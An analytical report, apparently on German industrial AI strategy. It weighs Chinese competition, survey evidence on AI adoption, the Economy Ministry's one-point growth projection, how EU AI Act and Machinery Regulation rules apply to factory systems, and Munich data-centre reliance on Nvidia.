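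The decline sped up in 2026. In the first half of the year, Germany sold China goods worth €36.4 billion and bought goods worth €89.1 billion, according to All About Industries' *China Remains the Top Trading Partner for Germany* (2026). Exports were down more than 12% from a year earlier, according to preliminary data in Wagner's *German trade deficit with China grows* (2026). China was Germany's second-largest export market in 2021, when it bought €104 billion of German goods, according to the Gulf Times, but it is now the ninth-largest.

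Barkin and Williams calculated in February that German exports to China would sink to about €63 billion by 2028 if they kept falling at the average rate of the past three years. If they fell by 12% a year, they would reach that level in 2027. But monthly figures vary a lot, and exports to China rose by 4.7% in August, according to Trading Economics' *German Exports Fall for the First Time in 6 Months* (2026).

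Chinese customs recorded a much smaller fall, with imports from Germany down 1.7% in yuan in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Imports From Germany Drop*. Exchange rates may explain part of the difference. Customs offices also usually include freight in the value of imports and record them by country of origin. Chinese data can therefore count German goods that arrive through another country as imports from Germany, even if German data don't count them as exports to China. Both sets of figures show a decline, but the true decline could be well below 12%.

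According to the Chinese figures, imports from France rose by 19% and those from Italy by 13%, so China is still buying from Europe. But Germany sells a lot of what Chinese companies have learned to make themselves, above all cars and equipment.

Chinese companies are also selling more of this equipment in Germany. German imports of Chinese machinery rose by 11.6% in 2025 to €13.9 billion, according to osna.fm. The consultancy Rosa & Roubini (2026) noted that Germany now buys more capital goods (machines and other production equipment) from China than it sells there. This is probably a more serious change than the loss of car sales for a country that supplied much of the equipment for China's industrial growth.

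### Competition in other export markets

Exports to China made up just over 5% of German exports in 2025, so Germany could withstand losing more of them if it kept its position in other markets. Barkin and Williams present evidence that it is losing that position. United Nations trade data show that Chinese firms have overtaken German ones in world exports of machinery and power-generation equipment, and are about to do so in road vehicles and chemicals. Chinese exporters have also gained market share in large emerging economies, with their share of all imports rising over three years by 3 percentage points in Brazil and 7.2 points in Indonesia.

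The trade data are stronger evidence because they compare the two countries in the same industries. The figures for Brazil and Indonesia cover all imports, and Chinese companies could have taken those sales from American or Japanese firms. Chinese gains were smaller in the EU, Britain and Turkey, where German exporters benefit from short distances and trade agreements. This suggests that customers there don't choose on price alone, or that tariffs and transport costs still protect German firms.

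China's exports have grown by more than 40% in volume since the pandemic while its imports have barely risen, according to the Centre for European Reform, so producers elsewhere must be losing sales. Germany's overall exports have not fallen so far, and were 4.4% higher in January to August 2026 than a year earlier. That figure is in euros and includes price increases. Because it covers all goods, machine builders could still have had a bad year, but it is inconsistent with a general collapse in German exports.

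### What better factory software could change

China's advantage has at least six sources, and AI in German factories affects them very unequally.

| Source of the advantage | What factory software can do about it |
|---|---|
| Energy | Reduce the amount a plant uses, but not the price |
| Wages | Reduce the hours of work in each product |
| Scale | Make small batches cheaper, but not enlarge the market |
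| Subsidies | Nothing |
| Exchange rate | Nothing |
| Product quality | Find more faults and shorten development |

Labor is the most promising cost to cut with AI. Wages are higher in Germany than in China, so software that saves the same number of hours saves a German firm more money. Energy offers less in most industries because it is a small part of the cost of a car or a machine. It is a larger part in chemicals, but a plant that already runs efficiently can do little about high energy prices.

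In a hypothetical example, a Chinese supplier makes a pump for €100 and a German one makes it for €135, matching the largest cost gap that European car suppliers report. The German firm spends €80 on materials and parts, €30 on labour, €5 on energy and €20 on machines and overheads. Software then cuts the cost of materials and parts by 2%, labour by 15%, and energy, machines and overheads by 10%.

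- Materials: €1.60 saved
- Labour: €4.50 saved
- Energy, machines and overheads: €2.50 saved
- New cost: €126.40

The German firm has closed about a quarter of the gap. These assumptions are generous, because the €8.60 saving is 6.4% of the original cost, while the top of Bosch's estimated range was about 2.3% of its sales. If the Chinese supplier uses similar software and saves 5%, its pump costs €95 and the gap widens again to more than €31.

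The exchange rate matters more in this example. With the same price in yuan, the Chinese pump would cost almost €125 at the mid-2022 rate, before the yuan lost nearly a fifth of its value. Real suppliers pay for some materials in dollars, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still easily exceed what the software saves.

#### How much depends on quality

The case for AI is stronger if Chinese companies win because of their products. Zhan Yubo, an economist at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, told Yicai that improvements in China's high-end equipment were the main reason for falling German exports. Zhan works at a Chinese state institute and so has reason to prefer this explanation to subsidies. But Rosa & Roubini also conclude that the export surge reflects real technological progress as well as excess capacity.

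German carmakers' market share in China fell by a third on average between 2022 and 2025, and Volkswagen's profits from its Chinese joint ventures fell by 60%. Yet German carmakers build many of the cars they sell in China at local plants, where they pay Chinese wages and energy prices, and a weak yuan does not put those cars at a disadvantage. Much of the loss must therefore have causes other than wages, energy prices and the exchange rate. Buyers may have preferred the Chinese cars, rivals may have brought out new models faster, or the authorities may have steered customers towards local brands, as Barkin and Williams say they have.

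AI can help with the first two, though mostly outside the factory. A virtual factory gets a new model into production sooner. It doesn't improve the car's screen, voice control or driver assistance, which Chinese buyers can compare in the showroom.

### Where German firms still lead

Germany's machine builders are in better shape than their trade with China suggests. Germany exported machinery worth €99.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than twice the €47.9 billion it imported, according to Eurometal's *German machinery exports fall in H1 2026, uncertainty persists for H2*. Exports fell 0.8% in value but 2.5% after adjusting for prices, so German firms were charging more on average than a year earlier. Companies that lose their technical lead usually have to cut prices to keep selling, so many of these firms probably still make something that customers can't easily get elsewhere.

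Fertigungstechnik's *VDMA* (2026) reported that machinery exports from Baden-Württemberg, a centre of the industry, fell by only 1.4% to €22.8 billion despite a marked drop in business with China. Exports have stabilised after several years of heavy losses but have not recovered.

The best evidence of a German lead in automation comes from the Chinese government. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) calls for stronger efforts to replace imported industrial control systems, the hardware and software that run machines and production lines. Siemens is one of the largest suppliers of these systems. The ministry would have no reason to push for replacements if Chinese products already dominated the market.

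German firms also have their best chance of selling AI in control systems. A factory that runs on Siemens controllers can add Siemens's AI to them without rebuilding its lines, while switching suppliers requires new programs and training and could stop production. This protects Siemens much more in existing factories than in new ones, and China is building a large share of the world's new factories.

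### German firms that go to China for AI

Some German companies have responded by using Chinese technology. BMW announced in 2025 that it would put AI from Alibaba and DeepSeek into cars for the Chinese market. Volkswagen develops driver assistance in China through a joint venture with Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of chips and software for cars. In robotics, the Chinese appliance maker Midea took over Kuka, Germany's best-known producer of industrial robots, in 2017.

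These arrangements make sense for the companies. A carmaker that wants to sell in China needs features that Chinese drivers like, and it can develop them faster with local partners and data. It can also learn methods there that it later uses in Wolfsburg or Munich.

Barkin and Williams point out that German carmakers now have to reinvest their Chinese profits in China instead of sending them home, so even a comeback would mostly create jobs and value there rather than in Germany. Volkswagen could therefore become very good at AI and still employ fewer people in Germany.

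## From pilot projects to economic growth

German firms are adopting AI quickly, but mostly to write texts, answer customers and handle administration. By Bitkom's figures, only about one firm in eight uses it in production. The Economy Ministry projects that AI could add at least one percentage point to annual growth, but factories would need to use it much more widely and gain much more from it than they have so far. Most independent estimates for Germany are lower than the ministry's, and a large American study of manufacturers found that productivity fell at first when they adopted AI.

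### What holds projects back

Ishansh Gupta of BMW blames German firms' perfectionism for pilot projects that never reach normal operations. If this were the main problem, surveys should show many projects stuck in trials, and firms should often complain about the quality of AI output.

Many projects seem to be stuck. In telephone interviews commissioned by Germany's network regulator in late 2024, about 30% of 808 firms said they used AI, and most of those were still testing it, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2025). Bitkom's *Industrielle KI am Standort Deutschland skalieren* (2026) describes numerous industrial pilots and calls the step to broad use the decisive challenge, especially for small and medium-sized firms. In September 2026, nine out of ten firms still saw themselves at the beginning with AI, according to Bitkom's *Erstmals nutzt die Mehrheit der Unternehmen KI* (2026). However,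 these surveys don't follow individual projects, so they can't show what share of German pilots reaches regular use, or whether American and Chinese firms do better.

Firms complain about quality less often than Gupta's account would suggest. Schäfer's *Bitkom-Umfrage* reports the obstacles that firms named in Bitkom's September survey, which covered 603 firms with at least 20 employees.

| Obstacle | Firms without AI | Firms with AI |
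|---|---|---|
| Lack of technical know-how | 85% | Not reported |
| Legal hurdles or uncertainty | 66% | 56% |
| Costs that are hard to predict | 63% | 54% |
| Too few staff | 51% | Not reported |
| Lack of the necessary data | 40% | Not reported |
| Data protection requirements | Not reported | 66% |
| Fear that company data could fall into the wrong hands | Not reported | 45% |
| Lack of acceptance among employees | Not reported | 42% |
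| Poor results | Not reported | 26% |
| No suitable use | 30% | 11% |

A perfectionist firm would surely complain about poor results, but only a quarter of users do. Gupta's criticism of German managers could still be partly right, because few people name their own timidity as an obstacle, and some may cite "legal uncertainty" instead because it sounds more respectable.

Many smaller firms have never started using AI, so perfectionism can't be their problem. Only 18% of firms without AI had considered using it, according to *Befragung zu IT-Technologien* (Knauth, 2026), a report on the latest official survey. Since 63% of firms with at least ten employees don't use AI, about half of all such firms have neither used nor considered it. Similarly, 77% of non-users in Austria had not considered AI, and only 5% gave a lack of benefit as their reason (Statistik Austria, 2026).

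Gupta's explanation fits large companies like BMW better, and their caution is partly reasonable. A bad inspection system can let a faulty brake through, which is more serious than a chatbot user having to ask again. In November 2025, DW reported that Bosch and Volkswagen had long confined AI projects in their factories to limited trials, and that legal and safety concerns were often the reason for such limits. The author Thomas Ramge put more of the blame on management, telling DW that many firms lacked a clear AI strategy and the ability to manage change.

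Cost is another likely reason pilots stall. Half of the firms in Bitkom's survey named data preparation as a source of costs, and 41% named integration with existing systems. Only 21% named software subscriptions, and 8% the actual use of AI. A pilot can avoid much of the expense of data preparation and integration by using a small, hand-cleaned dataset and running beside the old system. Even a bold manager might stop after a successful trial because regular operation requires that spending.

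Works councils, the elected bodies that represent employees, have a say when German employers introduce technology that can monitor staff. They don't appear to be a major obstacle to AI adoption. Gasparro and Wiemann (2026) found in *Nutzung und Verwendung von KI* that establishments in Baden-Württemberg with a works council use AI more often than those without one. Large firms are more likely both to have a works council and to use AI, so this doesn't mean that works councils speed up adoption.

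### Why the surveys disagree

The official share of companies using AI in 2026 is 37%, up from 26% a year earlier, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Bitkom's figure is 20 percentage points higher, and the ifo Institute's is nearly as high, as FinanzNachrichten.de's *Unternehmen mit KI-Nutzung jetzt in der Mehrheit* (2026) reported in June. Zimmermann's KfW paper *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2026) found much lower use in the Mittelstand. IAB (2026), the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, asked only about generative AI, which produces text, images or program code.

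| Survey | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share | By size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitkom, September 2026 | 603 firms with 20 or more employees | Using AI | 57% | Not reported |
| ifo, June 2026 | Firms of various sectors | AI built into business processes | 54.5% | Not reported |
| Destatis, 2026 | Firms with 10 or more employees | Using AI technologies | 37% | 33% with 10–49 employees, 73% of large firms |
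| IAB, 2025 | Establishments of all sizes | Using generative AI | Nearly 25% | Higher in large establishments |
| Zimmermann, February 2026 | Mittelstand firms, including very small ones | Using AI | 20% | 36% with 50 or more employees |

Firm size explains much of the gap between the KfW and Bitkom figures, because KfW counts many tiny firms that Bitkom leaves out. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Bitkom and Destatis, because their minimum firm sizes are close. Chance doesn't explain the whole gap either, since a random sample of 603 firms has a margin of error of about 4 points.

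The wording and the choice of respondents may matter more. A manager whose staff use a chatbot might tell Bitkom that the firm uses AI, but tick none of the options when asked about particular technologies. Firms interested in digital technology may also be more likely to answer a digital association's questions. Survey dates matter too, because use is rising fast. Bitkom's figure rose by 21 percentage points in a year, so two otherwise identical surveys four months apart could differ by 7 points.

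For most purposes, Destatis is the best guide, because it asks comparable questions each year and has no products to promote, but all the surveys show the same trend. Use rose only from 11% of firms in 2021 to 12% in 2023, according to ZEW's *AI Adoption Stagnates in German Companies*. It then rose quickly as chatbots spread. Industrial systems such as Bosch's anomaly detection were already running by then, so most of the growth was in a different kind of AI.

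#### Germany beside other countries

Germany is above the European average in AI use but behind the leaders. In 2025, 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI, compared with 42% in Denmark, 37.8% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, according to Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025*. Germany's share was 26% and Austria's 30%. In 2026, Germany's share was 37%, roughly Finland's level a year earlier. AI use grew fastest among large German firms, from the 57% idw reported for 2025 to 73% in 2026.

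Comparisons with the United States are usually based on workers instead of firms. *Stärkere KI-Nutzung kann Europas Wachstum beleben* (Borrmann, 2026) reports that 43.0% of employees in the United States use AI at work, compared with 31.3% in the EU. These figures support the view that Americans adopt AI faster, but they don't measure AI use in factories. China's figures on AI in manufacturing cover selected model factories, so they can't be compared with a survey of ordinary German firms.

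### Little of it is industrial

The International Trade Administration reported that only 17% of German manufacturers used AI in 2023, while the BDI's more recent figure is about 47%. This puts manufacturers ahead of sectors such as construction, retail and hospitality, which DW described as hesitant. But the IAB found that generative AI was used most in information and communication, finance and other knowledge-intensive services.

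Most of the AI uses that firms report are outside production. Of the firms using AI in the Destatis survey, 35% used it for marketing or sales, 31% for administration and 28% for accounting and finance. The most common technologies generated images, video or sound. *KI wird zum Infrastrukturstandard der deutschen Wirtschaft* (Pappelbaum, 2026) likewise lists administration, data analysis and programming among the main uses in ifo's survey.

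In Bitkom's survey, 22% reported using AI in production. This must be a share of AI users, because 72% reported using AI for customer enquiries and only 57% of all firms use AI. About 13% of firms with at least 20 employees (22% of 57%) therefore use AI in production. Many of the others are service companies with no production, so the share among manufacturers is higher.

KfW's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Mittelstand* (Zimmermann, 2026) found that 14% of Mittelstand firms used AI to generate language and 10% to recognise text, but only 3% used it for data analytics and 1% to let machines move autonomously. These figures include service firms such as hairdressers and tax advisers, but a technology that 1% of the Mittelstand uses can't yet have much effect on national growth.

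DW's November article seems to contradict this, citing ifo for the claim that more than 70% of carmakers and their suppliers already used AI in production. But the BDI, which also relies on ifo's data, saw no widespread integration into production. The 70% may well be the share that use AI anywhere in the company, including in marketing.

Training AI on firms' own data is central to the strategy that Krüger and Merz support, but few firms do it. IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026) reports that, among establishments using generative AI, 90% rely on generally available models, 16% use purchased models trained with their own data, and 6% have developed their own. About a quarter of establishments use generative AI, so at most 5% or 6% of all establishments have a generative model trained on their own data. Fewer than half of the establishments using generative AI had spent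 any money on it in the previous financial year. The survey leaves out older kinds of industrial AI, such as fault detectors, so the share of firms with an AI model of any kind trained on their own data is somewhat higher.

The government wants more than 50% of small and medium-sized manufacturers to use AI in their core processes by 2029, according to Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Technologie-Roadmap* (2026). But the indicator the roadmap proposes is the share of these firms that use AI. A pump manufacturer that only uses a chatbot to write its brochures would count, so the indicator could pass 50% without the government reaching its goal.

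### Where one percentage point might come from

DW's two articles worded the ministry's projection differently. The November article said AI in general could add at least one percentage point a year to growth from 2026 onward, while the February article said the same gain would come from widespread use of AI in industry. The difference is large because manufacturing produces only about a fifth of German output.

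The government's own overview of AI's potential, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, does not include the projection. Its highest estimate for Germany comes from IW Consult, a research firm linked to the German Economic Institute, which puts the potential at €440 billion of additional value added in 2034. Higher productivity accounts for €330 billion of this, and Germany's own AI infrastructure and research for €110 billion. The total is nearly 10% of current GDP, or about one percentage point a year if the gain builds steadily from 2025.

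The ministry may have used a similar estimate of what AI could add if firms used it fully. If so, it made that potential sound like a forecast. The overview itself can't be the source because it appeared after the projection.

#### What the numbers would have to be

A simple formula shows what the industrial version of the projection requires:

gain in growth = industry's share of output × share of firms adopting each year × productivity gain per adopter

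Manufacturing's share of output is 19.7%. If 11% of manufacturers adopted AI each year, the current pace for all firms, each would have to become 46% more productive to add one point to growth:

0.197 × 0.11 × 0.46 ≈ 0.01

| Manufacturers adopting each year | Gain each one needs |
|---|---|
| 11% | 46% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 33% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

The scenario in the last row looks achievable, but it would provide the extra growth only once, because no firms would be left to adopt AI the following year. To add one percentage point a year for five years, manufacturers would have to become about 25% more productive on average, however adoption was spread over the period. If 11% of firms adopted AI each year and each became 5% more productive, growth would rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

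The formula also treats all firms as equally large, which inflates its estimate. Most large firms have already adopted AI, so the next adopters will be smaller and contribute less to output.

Even if AI alone raised productivity by 7% a year at all of the 47% of manufacturers that use it, economic growth would rise by only about 0.65 percentage points. That 7% is the overall rate at Siemens's Erlangen plant. Assuming a gain every year addresses an objection that a supporter of the projection could raise, that firms keep finding new uses for AI after adopting it.

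Gains outside manufacturing would help much more. When the formula is applied to the whole economy, each new adopter has to become about 9% more productive at the current pace of adoption. That is ambitious but possible, which makes the November version of the projection considerably more plausible than the February one. Much of the growth would then come from offices, shops and banks, where Germany's machine data and factory expertise are of little use.

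Higher productivity doesn't automatically increase output. If a manufacturer can make the same number of pumps with fewer workers but can't sell more pumps, the economy grows only if the workers it no longer needs produce something else. Germany's labor shortage makes it easier for them to find other work than it would be in a country with high unemployment. Chinese competition makes it harder for manufacturers to sell more.

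### What other economists expect

Most estimates for Germany are below one point.

- The IAB's scenario adds 0.8 points a year on average over 15 years, or €4.5 trillion in total, according to IAB (2025). It assumes broad adoption, as heise online's *AI to drive economic growth despite shrinking population* noted.
- Bloomberg Economics expects 0.2 to 0.7 points a year over the next decade, as reported in eWeek's *Germany Eyes €300B AI Boost as Worker Shortage Grows*.
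- The BDI thinks that Germany's potential growth, the rate its economy can sustain, could be about 0.3 points higher by the end of the decade.

The BDI's figure is the most damaging for the ministry, because industry's own federation expects less than a third of what the ministry projects.

International estimates vary far more. The economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate is the lowest in the Bertelsmann Stiftung's range, according to Fiedler. In a February paper for KfW, Zimmermann cites estimates from 0.05 to 2.8 points and judges the effect on growth so far to be small. This range doesn't rule out the ministry's figure, but it gives no reason to treat one point as a minimum. The German Economic Institute took a middle position in a study for German business associations. It expects AI to return Germany to modest productivity growth, but not a "productivity miracle", according to heise online's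 *Expert opinion*.

#### Evidence from firms

In Bitkom's September survey, two-thirds of German firms that use AI said it had improved their competitive position, but only 45% saw a measurable contribution to the company's success. Managers were judging their own decisions, so even these figures probably overstate the benefits.

Larger and more productive firms adopt new technologies first (IWH, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt*, 2026), so comparing AI users with non-users can also overstate AI's effect. If AI users are 10% more productive than other firms, they may have had that lead before they bought any AI.

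Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, analysed survey data on German firms using statistical methods designed to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the kind of firm that adopts it. They found that AI raised productivity. Their data predate the spread of chatbots, so the result is more relevant to industrial AI than most of the newer surveys are. But the firms using AI then were pioneers, and later adopters may gain less from it.

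In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang, Kroff and colleagues (2025) analyzed US Census Bureau data on tens of thousands of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Productivity among AI adopters initially fell by about 1.3 percentage points, and by much more once the researchers accounted for differences between adopters and other firms. Productivity fell most at older firms. Firms that had adopted AI before 2017 and survived later grew faster than others.

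This pattern is called a productivity J-curve, because performance dips before it rises. A factory that introduces AI has to reorganise its work, train people and often run the old and new systems side by side before it earns anything from the change. The Mittelstand consists largely of long-established firms, so the American results suggest that rapidly expanding AI in German factories could reduce growth in the first years. The results also offer some support for Gupta, since the firms that accepted the losses early were the ones that benefited later.

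The ministry's timetable fits the J-curve better than its projection does. Reiche wants AI applications to be standard in industry by 2030, according to *Reiche* (2026), an article on deutschland.de. If widespread use is still four years away, the growth that depends on it can hardly begin in 2026.

### Growth in 2026

The German economy grew by 0.2% in 2025, according to the German Federal Government's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026), and by April the government expected growth of only 0.5% for 2026. A moderate upswing seemed to have begun early in the year, according to IWH's *Konjunktur aktuell* (2026), but an energy crisis followed. The worldwide AI boom supported growth mainly elsewhere, because East Asia makes much of the equipment and much of the investment is in the United States.

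Weak growth alone doesn't disprove the ministry's projection. If AI added a full percentage point, 0.5% growth would mean that the economy would otherwise have shrunk by 0.5%, which is conceivable in an energy crisis. The projection is harder to reconcile with the government's longer-term figures. In January, before the crisis, the government put potential growth at an average of 0.5% a year from 2025 to 2030, according to Projektgruppe Gemeinschaftsdiagnose (2026). If that included one point from AI, Germany's productive capacity would otherwise be shrinking every year. The official forecasters probably did not include the ministry's extra point.

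Joachim Nagel, the president of the Bundesbank, said in April that AI's economic impact was still far less apparent in aggregate statistics than in individual applications. Nagel (2026) compared this with the early spread of electricity. If the comparison holds, German factories may eventually gain a great deal from AI, but those gains will start several years later than the Economy Ministry expects.

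## European rules and American suppliers

Advocates of the German strategy promise "trustworthy AI", meaning clear rules and European control. So far they can offer only part of each. The EU's strictest AI rules will cover few factory systems, may not apply to machines until August 2028, and depend on technical standards that mostly don't exist yet. German companies run the Munich data centre, which gives the data there real protection. But the chips and much of the basic software come from Nvidia, so the United States could stop the centre from expanding, though it could not easily switch it off.

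### Which factory systems are high-risk

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems strictly and places few requirements on most others. AI in a factory is high-risk if it protects people from a machine that an outside body must check before sale, or if it is used for a purpose the Act lists separately, such as hiring or rating workers.

| Use in a factory | Status under the AI Act | Reason |
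|---|---|---|
| Finding scratches on a housing | Not high-risk | Quality control unrelated to safety |
| Planning the order of jobs on the machines | Not high-risk | Improves performance |
| Predicting when a bearing will wear out | Usually not high-risk | Maintenance, unless a wrong prediction could hurt someone |
| Stopping a robot when a person comes near | High-risk if the machine needs an outside check | Protects people |
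| Assigning tasks according to workers' individual behaviour, or rating their performance | High-risk | On the list of employment uses |
| Reading workers' emotions from their faces | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Too intrusive at work |

The strict rules are therefore unlikely to apply to BMW's collision check, Siemens's production planning and most of Bosch's fault detection. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes this clearer. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The law's introduction excludes systems meant solely for convenience, automation, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety.

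The new definition still covers any component whose failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. The purpose of a model that steers a robot arm is automation, but a wrong movement could break someone's ribs. If a separate controller reliably limits speed and force, the maker can argue that a model failure endangers nobody. Without such a controller, the exclusion for automation probably won't exempt the model. It is unclear whether the exclusion applies to the general models that companies are now testing in humanoid robots.

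### A robot cell as an example

Suppose a machine builder sells a cell in which a robot loads heavy castings into a milling machine, with a fence to keep people out. The company wants to replace the fence with cameras and a neural network that recognises people and stops the robot when somebody comes too close.

This system exists to protect people, so it is a safety component. It is also high-risk if it needs an outside check. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to take effect in January 2027, always requires one for safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A network that keeps learning in the factory clearly belongs in this group, but the status of one that stops learning before delivery is open to dispute. The regulation also requires an outside check of devices that detect people, unless the maker follows official standards that cover them fully.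 Machinery law has no such standards for AI yet, so the company should expect a check whether or not its network keeps learning.

Under the original AI Act, the robot cell would have had to meet that law's requirements from August 2027. The amendment instead requires the European Commission to add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists the parts of the AI Act that these requirements must reflect. The exact wording is still to come, but the table shows what those parts would mean for the cell.

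| Duty | What the machine builder would have to show or record |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How the system could fail to protect someone, such as a worker crouching behind a pallet |
| Training data | That the pictures include people of different sizes, dark overalls, steam and poor light |
| Technical documentation | How the network works, how the company trained and tested it, and which version is in the cell |
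| Logs | When the system detected a person and when the robot stopped |
| Instructions | Where the cameras must hang, how much light they need and what the system cannot recognise |
| Human oversight | Who can stop or override the system, and how |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | How often it misses people, and what happens if a lens is dirty or someone tampers with the pictures |
| Quality management | Who in the company approves changes to the network |
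| Monitoring after sale | Near misses at customers' plants, and reports of serious accidents to the authorities |

Large machine builders already keep similar files for conventional safety systems. The accuracy requirement is harder. Engineers commonly expect a robot's safety functions to have less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. For a relay, they can calculate this from the failure rates of its parts, but a neural network has no such parts, so they have to test it. The number of hours without a failure that they need for 95% confidence is roughly:

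test hours = 3 / permitted failures per hour

Showing that a system fails no more than once in a million hours requires three million hours of testing without a failure. That would take a single cell 342 years, or 1,000 cells about four months. Changing the network could mean repeating the whole test.

A cheaper option for the company is to leave the emergency stop to a conventional laser scanner and use the AI only to slow the robot earlier, so that the scanner rarely has to stop it. The AI then saves production time without anyone's safety depending on it, and the maker has a good case that the AI is not high-risk. Engineers would have reason to build the cell this way even without the AI Act.

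### What became of the Digital Omnibus

Governments and industry had pressed for changes before the strict rules took effect. In July 2025, the chief executives of Siemens and SAP, whose companies both supply the Munich centre, called for a fundamental revision of the AI Act. On 18 November 2025, Germany and France asked for a one-year delay to the high-risk rules. The Commission published its amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, the next day.

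The title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) mentioned only the AI Act and a civil aviation law. The final title also includes the Machinery Regulation, so the special treatment of machines evidently came out of the negotiations. This treatment followed sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry, according to *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026). The stated aim was to spare manufacturers two overlapping sets of rules.

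Parliament approved the amendment in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The member states gave their final approval later that month, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law took effect on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk rules would have applied.

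| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as rating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products other than machinery, such as lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery | 2 August 2027, under the AI Act | By 2 August 2028, under the Machinery Regulation |

Germany got the delay it had asked for, plus four more months for the listed uses. The machinery industry got its own regime but not an exemption from AI rules.

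Ståhl and Romani, who work for the European Trade Union Confederation, object that workers will have weaker protection in the meantime. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to explain why. They are right to complain about uncertainty, because neither workers nor manufacturers know exactly what the new requirements will be.

But the amendment took no existing protection away from machine operators, since the high-risk rules for machinery would have started only in August 2027. If the Commission meets its deadline, operators will lose at most a year of protection. The Machinery Regulation also addresses part of the forklift example. From January 2027, it requires makers of machines with self-evolving or autonomous control systems to make it possible to record safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, though the AI Act would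 require more.

A grace period could create a larger gap. Makers of high-risk AI systems can keep selling a design indefinitely if they lawfully sold the first unit before the deadline and don't change the design significantly. It is unclear whether the Commission will treat machinery the same way. If it does, a company that launches its robot cell in July 2028 could sell the same model for years without meeting the new requirements. This would be a poor incentive for safety software, because it would reward companies for rushing a product out and then leaving it unchanged.

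### Do clear rules win customers?

Advocates of clear rules argue, plausibly, that customers of German machine builders may trust AI more readily if it comes with the kind of certification the builders' equipment has carried for decades. A bakery that cannot judge the neural network in a packaging robot can still check whether an outside body has assessed it.

The AI Act's rules apply to everyone who sells in the EU. A Chinese manufacturer that meets them can advertise the same certificate in Stuttgart as its German competitor. The law could therefore increase sales of trustworthy machines without giving German firms an advantage. In Brazil or Indonesia, where the law doesn't apply, the certificate helps only if customers value it enough to pay for it.

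The rules are also not yet clear. Manufacturers usually prove that they comply with EU product law by following harmonised standards, which turn general duties into specific tests. The Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Machine builders may use standards written for the AI Act until machinery law has its own, but this helps little while most of the AI Act standards are unfinished.

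German companies lobbied to change the AI Act, which is the best available evidence against the idea that the Act is a selling point for them. They would have had little reason to lobby if they expected it to win them customers. The evidence is not conclusive, because companies could want one set of rules instead of two and still want strict rules.

The opposing claim, that the AI Act slows products down, has more support, but the effect has not been measured well. Over half of the AI-using firms in Bitkom's September survey named legal hurdles or uncertainty as an obstacle, though that answer covers all kinds of law. EU lawmakers acknowledge in the amending regulation that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, which they attribute to late standards and late preparations by national authorities. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) considers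 the high-risk requirements excessive and the amendment more cosmetic than real, because it mostly gives more time to comply.

The high-risk duties for machines have not started, so companies can report what they spend on preparing, but nobody can have measured the cost of complying. The law has evidently not kept advanced robots out of European factories, because BMW and Mercedes-Benz have both tested humanoids there, but a supervised trial is easier to arrange than putting a product on sale.

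Uncertainty about the rules probably does more damage at present than their strictness. A company that needs two years to develop a machine for sale in August 2028 has to begin now, before it knows the requirements. A large manufacturer can assign lawyers and engineers to follow the drafts, but a firm with 60 employees is more likely to wait or leave the AI out. The amendment simplifies documentation for small and mid-sized companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but small machine builders will benefit fully only if the Commission repeats these concessions in the machinery rules.

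### Who supplies each layer at Munich

European control is easier to assess because Telekom has named most of its suppliers. The table shows who provides each layer of the Munich centre and what would probably happen if American companies stopped delivering.

| Layer | Suppliers at Munich | If American deliveries stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Installed chips keep working, but Telekom gets no new ones and few spare parts |
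| Data-centre operation | Polarise for the hardware; Telekom for the network and security | Little changes |
| Cloud software | T-Systems (T Cloud), SAP (Business Technology Platform), Nvidia (programming and simulation libraries) | The German software continues; Nvidia's gets no updates |
| AI models | Models from customers and from Telekom's catalogue; Soofi, still in training | Downloaded models keep working; models that run on American servers could disappear |
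| Applications | Siemens, SAP, PhysicsX of London | They continue, but those that use Nvidia's libraries age with them |

Kühn reported that Krüger said at the opening that technological sovereignty is stronger when companies can rely on a European provider. This is true of the second layer and much of the third. Telekom decides who may enter the building, who gets computing time and where it stores the data, and a customer can sue it in a German court.

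In the other layers, Nvidia supplies software as well as chips. Most AI software uses Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's own programming system. Developers can move a program to another maker's chips, but they often have to rewrite and retest parts of it. Customers in Munich who build digital twins also use Nvidia's Omniverse libraries, according to Schindera. Switching to another supplier becomes more expensive the longer a company uses these tools.

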